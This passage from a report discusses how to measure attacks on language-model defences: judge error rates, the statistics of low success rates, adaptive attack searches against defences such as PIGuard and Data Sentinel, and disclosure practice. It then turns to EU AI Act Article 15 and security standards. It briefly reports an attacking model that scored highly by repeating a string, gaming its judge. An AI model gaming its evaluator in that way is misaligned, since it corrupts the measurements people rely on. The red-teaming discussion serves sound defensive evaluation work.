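TPR is the share of successful attacks that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. On the first system, the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%, so the reported rate is 60%. On the second, it has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16%, so the reported rate is 46%. The first system looks less secure only because the judge misses fewer successful attacks on it and counts more failed ones as successes.

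False alarms matter most when attacks rarely succeed. If 1% of attacks succeed, a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% give a reported success rate of about 5.9%, and most of the recorded successes are false alarms.

Automatic attackers can also learn to exploit the judge. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the attacking model earned a high score by repeating a string many times, without defeating the defence. The team therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

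### How much a low rate can prove

If every request has a 1% chance of succeeding on each independent attempt, an attacker who makes 100 attempts at one request has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. But an average success rate of 1% could also mean that one request in 100 always succeeds and the others never do. In that case, making 100 attempts at each request would succeed on only 1% of the requests. To tell these situations apart, a tester has to repeat each request and report its results separately.

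A test with no successes also leaves room for a substantial risk. Suppose 300 independent attempts all fail. The highest success rate *p* that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would produce such a clean result 5% of the time:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

If 300 attempts to attack a system all fail, the true success rate could still be about 1%, and an attacker with 100 attempts might have a 63% chance of getting through. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts without a success. These figures assume that the attempts are independent. Thirty rewordings of each of ten ideas provide much less evidence than 300 different ideas.

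These limits describe how a result might change with more cases of the same kind, but they don't cover new kinds of attack. Nasr and colleagues' fixed attack succeeded against MetaSecAlign in 5% of cases. If that means four out of 80, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 12%, yet the search succeeded in 96% of cases.

### When a search for attacks fails

When an adaptive attack fails, the defence may be strong or the attack may be weak. Dhouib and colleagues faced this ambiguity in October 2026 when they tested RAISED, their method of training models against prompt injection. They used PISmith, a published program that repeatedly queries a defended model and learns from the injections that work. For most combinations of model and defence, every attempt scored zero, so PISmith had no partial success to learn from and the scores did not show which attempts were closer to working.

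Adaptive attacks on RAISED had a 0% success rate, but the paper leaves these runs out of its results and limits its claims to fixed attacks, stating that a failed search is not evidence of robustness. This makes RAISED look less thoroughly tested than a defence whose paper reports a 0% success rate from the same evidence.

A search for attacks can also appear to be failing shortly before it succeeds. Against Data Sentinel, Nasr and colleagues' attacking model scored poorly at first, then found a few inputs that partly worked and quickly improved on them. If the team had stopped early, it would have wrongly recorded the defence as secure. The model's scores rose more gradually against the other defences in these experiments.

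Athalye and colleagues give several signs that an attack on an image classifier is failing for the wrong reasons:

- A one-step attack does better than one that takes many small steps.
- An attacker without the model's weights does better than one who has them.
- Trying changes at random finds errors that the gradient attack missed.
- The attack still fails when it may change the picture without limit. An attacker with that freedom could replace the picture entirely, so a working attack should always succeed.

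For language models, testers can at least run the same attack on the undefended system. The search succeeded in every case against undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, so its lower success rate of 71% against PIGuard is probably due to the defence. If an attack also fails without the defence, its failure with the defence is very little evidence that the defence works.

According to Athalye and colleagues, one working attack is enough to show that a defence can be bypassed, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. Testing alone cannot do that, but it can show that attackers with certain skills, access and time failed, which is useful to an operator who expects similar attackers.

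### What a report should include

Another team can check a security claim only if the report contains enough detail to repeat the test and to design a different one. Chouldechova and colleagues found that definitions of attack success rate are often ambiguous, and that the code published with a paper often leaves out the calculation. A report should include at least:

- The threat model, including whether the attacker knew about the defence and which scores or messages they could see.
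- The attacker's goals and how the testers chose them. If different attacks ran on different cases, as in He and colleagues' comparison, readers need results for the cases they have in common.
- The number of attempts per goal, and whether one success was enough.
- The attacker's budget in queries, computing and working hours, including searches that failed.
- The judge's instructions and its error rates for each system and each kind of attack.
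- The exact version and settings of the model, since a provider may change a hosted model without notice.
- The effect on normal use, with and without an attack.

The last item prevents a defence from looking good only because the defence stops the system from working. Dhouib and colleagues trained a model with an older method, SecAlign++, for twice as long as in their main comparison. The attack success rate on AgentDojo fell from 4.0% to 0.7%, but the model's score on a test of short Python programs fell from 64.6% to 13.4%. Reporting only the attack success rate would have made the longer training look like an improvement.

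Testers should also keep a record of every attempt and answer so that others can apply a different judge or count successes by request instead of by attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the data available from earlier studies were not detailed enough to reanalyse.

### Publishing attacks

Publishing a full report may help attackers. Nasr and colleagues accept that people could misuse their methods, but argue that keeping them private would be more dangerous, because developers would keep deploying defences that only appear to work. They published examples of successful attacks and urge designers of defences to release their code and make it easy for others to try to break the defences. Athalye and colleagues released their versions of the defences along with the attacks.

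This argument is strongest for research prototypes, since few people depend on them and other researchers need the details. It is weaker for a product in use, because anyone can try a published attack before the maker fixes the problem. Testers can often publish the test's design and results while withholding the exact text of the attacks, although outsiders then have to trust that the attacks were good.

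Secret test sets address a different problem, which is that developers can train against public attacks. A low attack success rate may then show only that the model has learned to recognise those attacks. Keeping the test secret makes this harder. But a secret list is still fixed, so it can't show how a defence handles an attacker who adapts. Outsiders also can't check its quality. The earlier study had published all 160 of its supposedly harmful requests, which allowed Chouldechova and colleagues to discover that some were harmless.

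In staged disclosure, the tester tells the maker about a flaw before publishing it, as Aim Security did with EchoLeak. This works best when one company can fix the flaw on its own servers, and less well for open weights that people have already downloaded. Many jailbreaks have no complete fix, so somebody has to decide how long to wait before publishing.

Independent evaluators can run adaptive attacks on an unreleased system and see details that the company would not publish. They can also report how the system performed while keeping dangerous material private. Their findings depend on the access, time and scope they get. For example, OpenAI set a one-week limit for METR and Redwood Research's analysis of the Hugging Face incident. Evaluators' reports should therefore state who set the scope, who paid, and whether the company could block publication.

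For a product in use, the best arrangement is probably an independent evaluator who adapts the attacks, publishes the method and results immediately, and releases the attacks once the maker has had time to respond. A secret test set is more useful for checking whether a new version is worse than the last, because that comparison requires the same attacks each time.

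## What laws and standards require

The EU's AI Act legally requires high-risk AI systems to meet standards of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Some systems are high-risk because they are used for purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, education or law enforcement. Others are high-risk because they are part of products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as medical scanners. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has fewer duties.

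### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

Article 15(1) requires an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", and consistent performance in all three throughout the system's life. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) explains that "accuracy" here means the ability to do the task the system was designed for, not the share of right answers. The provider has to judge the appropriate level from the system's purpose, its risks and the general state of the art.

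Under paragraph 2, the European Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness. In April 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues wrote that it was still unclear whether anyone was developing them.

Under paragraph 3, the provider must declare in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how that accuracy was measured. The technical documentation must also justify the choice of measures and give the expected accuracy, both overall and for the particular groups of people the system will affect.

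Paragraph 4 covers failures not caused by an attacker. A system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when it interacts with people or other systems. The provider may use backup or fail-safe plans to achieve this, but does not have to. If the system keeps learning after release, the provider must also address feedback loops, in which biased outputs become material for later learning.

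Paragraph 5 requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who try to change a system's use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control:

- data poisoning;
- model poisoning, which means tampering with pre-trained components;
- adversarial examples;
- confidentiality attacks, such as extracting training data or copying the model;
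- model flaws.

The paragraph mentions neither jailbreaks nor prompt injection. An injection hidden in a document fits the description of an input designed to cause a mistake, but a jailbreak fits less well because the attacker is often an authorised user. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) interprets the article as covering users who try to get round a system's safeguards, but no court has settled the question yet.

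*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) counts eight requirements in Article 15 of the EU AI Act and finds that it addresses a broader range of AI-specific risks than any of the Act's other articles on high-risk systems.

### New dates and an exemption for older designs

Providers do not have to meet these requirements yet. The requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready. Six days before that deadline, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) entered into force and moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

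The amendment also exempts some older systems. If a provider has lawfully sold or put into service even one unit of a design before the relevant date, it may keep selling that design without meeting the requirements until it changes the design significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but a private employer could use a hiring system first sold in November 2027 for many years without Article 15 ever applying to it. The exemption may also discourage repairs, because a provider that redesigns its system to resist a new attack might lose it.

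Some high-risk systems also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements. If the provider of such a system fulfils certain conditions of that law, it is treated as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. The provider still has to show accuracy and robustness separately.

### How a standard gives a presumption of conformity

EU product laws usually state the result a maker must achieve and leave the technical detail to harmonised standards. For the AI Act, the process has four stages:

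1. The Commission asks the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC for a standard. It made its first formal request for the AI Act in May 2023.
2. A committee of experts writes a draft, and national standards bodies collect comments on it in a public enquiry.
3. The committee revises the draft, and the national bodies vote on it.
4. The Commission assesses the standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

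After that, a provider that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume its system meets the requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence otherwise. Providers can use another method, but they then have to show that it is good enough.

CEN and CENELEC approved the first standard for the AI Act in June 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), it covers quality management (the procedures a company uses to run its AI work), and the Commission should publish the reference to it later in the year. The standard does not specify how accurate or secure a system has to be.

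The draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, went to public enquiry on 7 May 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the catalogue entry for the draft, gives 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date. If the committee meets that date, providers of Annex III systems will have less than 11 months to apply the standard before their deadline. The Commission also has to assess the standard within that time.

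CEN-CENELEC's draft *Artificial intelligence* (2026) sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each attack named in paragraph 5. It also includes a clause on generative models and defines direct and indirect prompt injection. Other clauses cover when to test, what to assume about the attacker's knowledge, and the criteria for passing. According to the draft, nobody can eliminate every risk. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use an alternative and justify it in the documentation.

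The companion draft on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, was still in preparation in April 2026. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to explain how to choose, measure and document performance, but not what score is good enough.

*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), calls for precise requirements, though it accepts that no standard can set thresholds for every system. It warns that a document containing only guidance cannot give a presumption of conformity, and that a long list of abstract requirements would do more harm than good. On cybersecurity, it recommends setting objectives mainly for the whole system, because protections inside a model cannot be expected to work perfectly. The test results on prompt injection support this advice.

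### Security duties for general-purpose models

Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build into their products. The strictest rules are for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to test it against attacks, report serious incidents and "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" (quoted in *COMPL-AI Framework*, 2024) for both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the amendment did not postpone them.

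*Regulating AI Agents* points out that Article 15 covers a finished system's resistance to manipulation, while the rules for general-purpose models also cover theft of the model itself. A hiring system could pass every test with manipulated CVs even if the weights of its underlying model were stored on an unprotected laptop.

Under Commitment 6 of the safety and security chapter in the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, a company states which attackers its security should stop. These must include non-state outsiders and the company's own staff. This goal is close to level SL3 on RAND's scale. Appendix 4 lists the security measures, including protection against insiders.

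Signing the Code is voluntary and does not give a presumption of conformity. If the Commission has assessed the Code as adequate, a company may rely on it to show compliance. The Commission can fine companies that break the underlying duties, whether or not they signed.

### ETSI, NIST and OWASP

Engineers also use several security baselines that no AI law requires. ETSI, a European standards organisation that works mainly on telecommunications, has published EN 304 223, which is based on a British government code of practice. Its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to the disposal of its data and models. Although it is a European standard, the Commission did not request it for the AI Act, so following it gives no presumption of conformity with the Act.

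The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the taxonomy of attacks by Vassilev and colleagues. In December 2025 it also released a preliminary draft of the Cyber AI Profile, which adapts its general cybersecurity framework to AI. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, publishes a list of the ten most serious risks in applications built on language models and another for agents. Prompt injection is first on the 2025 list for language-model applications.

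| Document | What it asks for | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | An appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Testing against attacks, incident reports, protection of the model | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| prEN 18282 | Measures, tests and documentation for each kind of attack | Nobody; once harmonised, it would give a presumption of conformity |
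| ETSI EN 304 223 | 13 principles of secure practice | Nobody, unless a contract requires it |
| NIST taxonomy | No specific measures; a common vocabulary for attacks and defences | Nobody |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Securing AI systems, using AI for defence, resisting attacks that use AI | Nobody |
| OWASP lists | Attention to ten common risks | Nobody |

The voluntary documents differ most in how specific they are. A programmer can check an application against OWASP's list in an afternoon, but the list doesn't address who at a company should have access to its model's weights. ETSI's principles cover access to weights but leave most technical choices open. None of these documents sets a maximum attack success rate.

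### US state laws on frontier developers

American states have concentrated on the developers of the most capable models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on companies with revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Each company must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it protects unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by outsiders or its own staff. It must follow this framework or face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

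The law does not set a minimum level of protection, so a company that promises little and keeps its promise complies. Customers and journalists can, however, use what is published to compare the company with its rivals.

The duty to report incidents is also narrow. Developers normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. A thief could copy a leading model without triggering this duty, and the harm might come years later. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours for reports.

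### The evidence a hiring system would need

For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff on questions that a provider of a hiring system should answer. The system extracts information from CVs and job descriptions, scores how well each applicant matches the job, and produces a ranked shortlist for a recruiter, who makes the final decision. The provider uses another company's language model and does not train it further.

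The table lists evidence that such a provider could collect. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) matches methods to Article 15, including three from the table: stress tests, checks for changes in the data and deliberately induced faults.

| Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Results for each type of job and group of applicants, with reasons for the measures and minimum levels chosen |
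| Consistency over time | The same tests repeated after every change of model or instructions, and checks on whether applicants or CVs have changed |
| Errors and faults | Results on scanned, misspelt and unusually arranged CVs, and on runs in which testers switch off a component |
| Backup plan, if used | A rehearsal in which recruiters screen a full day's applications by hand |
| Feedback loops, if the system learns from use | Recruiters' independent review of a random sample of rejected applicants |
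| Data and model poisoning | Origin of all data and model files, and the model supplier's account of its own checks |
| Adversarial examples | Adaptive tests with CVs that contain hidden instructions or misleading keywords |
| Confidentiality attacks | Attempts to extract other applicants' details or the system's instructions |
| Model flaws | A record of known weaknesses, fixes and repeat tests |

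The choice of measure affects even the first row. Suppose 50 of 1,000 applicants are suitable. A system that rejects everybody is useless, but it is right about 950 of them, so its accuracy is 95%. A second system shortlists 100 people, 40 of them suitable. It is right about those 40 and about the 890 unsuitable people it rejects, so its accuracy is lower, at 93%. Instead of accuracy, the provider should report that the second system finds 80% of suitable applicants and that 40% of the people on its shortlist are suitable.

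That 80% could still hide a lower rate for older applicants. If 10 of the 50 suitable applicants are over 55, the system might find 36 of the 40 younger ones (90%) but only 4 of the 10 older ones (40%). With so few older applicants, the 95% confidence interval for their rate runs from about 12% to 74%, so the provider would need to test many more of them before declaring a figure for that group.

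The provider also depends on the company that supplies the model. The provider is responsible for the whole system, but may not know what the model's training data contained or when the supplier changes the model. Punzi and colleagues warn that such gaps can leave a provider without the evidence it needs. The amended Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on information, technical access and other help, and authorities can fine those that fail to do so. A small provider may have little power to negotiate with a large AI company, but it can now cite this shared legal duty.

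### What the wording leaves open

The law does not set a number for "appropriate". One provider of hiring systems could require its system to find at least 60% of suitable applicants and another could require 90%, and both could plausibly justify their choice. Most providers also assess their own systems. Among the uses in Annex III, outside assessment currently applies only to biometric systems, so a hiring system's figures don't need independent approval before it goes on sale. Authorities can check afterwards, and can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

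None of the laws described here requires a system to give the same answer twice. Article 15 requires consistent levels of performance, which can stay steady while individual results change. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 applicants score so close to the cut-off that rounding or random sampling decides the outcome, and each makes the shortlist half the time. Two runs would give different results for 15 people on average, though the system's overall accuracy would hardly change. A rejected applicant may care more about those 15 cases than about overall accuracy. A provider could address this by using deterministic inference or sending everyone near the cut-off to a recruiter, but Article 15 does not specifically require either.

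Evidence of security can also go out of date even if the system doesn't change. Where the Act does require an outside certificate, it can be valid for up to four or five years, depending on the type of system. During that time, someone may find an attack that defeats a defence that passed all its original tests. The system must still remain secure throughout its life, and the provider must monitor it in use. But a customer who sees only the certificate cannot tell whether anyone has tried the newer attacks on the system.

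### The case for flexible wording

A fixed threshold for accuracy or robustness would be wrong for many systems. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) compares a filter that selects safe videos for children with a system that detects shoplifters. The filter should reject some harmless videos rather than let a harmful one through. A shop may accept false alarms if the system catches most thieves. A single accuracy threshold would suit at most one of them. Robustness thresholds also depend on the system, since a limit on changes to pixels has no meaning for a CV.

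Numbers written into a law also become outdated. If the EU had required resistance to the best-known attacks of 2024, providers could now comply by training their models to recognise those attacks. A general duty to resist manipulation covers methods that nobody has invented yet, and authorities can expect more of providers as defences improve.

Tamponi and colleagues accept the need for flexibility but think the current wording leaves too much for each provider to decide. They suggest general standards for shared terms and principles, and more specific standards for each field. They also suggest a public collection of tests, to which providers could add new methods as they find them. The collection would also help outsiders, because standards are under copyright and usually cost money to read.

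Rules that are strict about test methods but flexible about results would resolve much of the disagreement. A standard could require every provider to use adaptive attacks, report them in full and repeat the tests at fixed intervals, without setting the same pass mark for hiring systems and medical scanners. The clause titles in prEN 18282 suggest that its committee is moving in this direction. The standard's final wording will determine whether a provider can still pass by running an old list of attacks.
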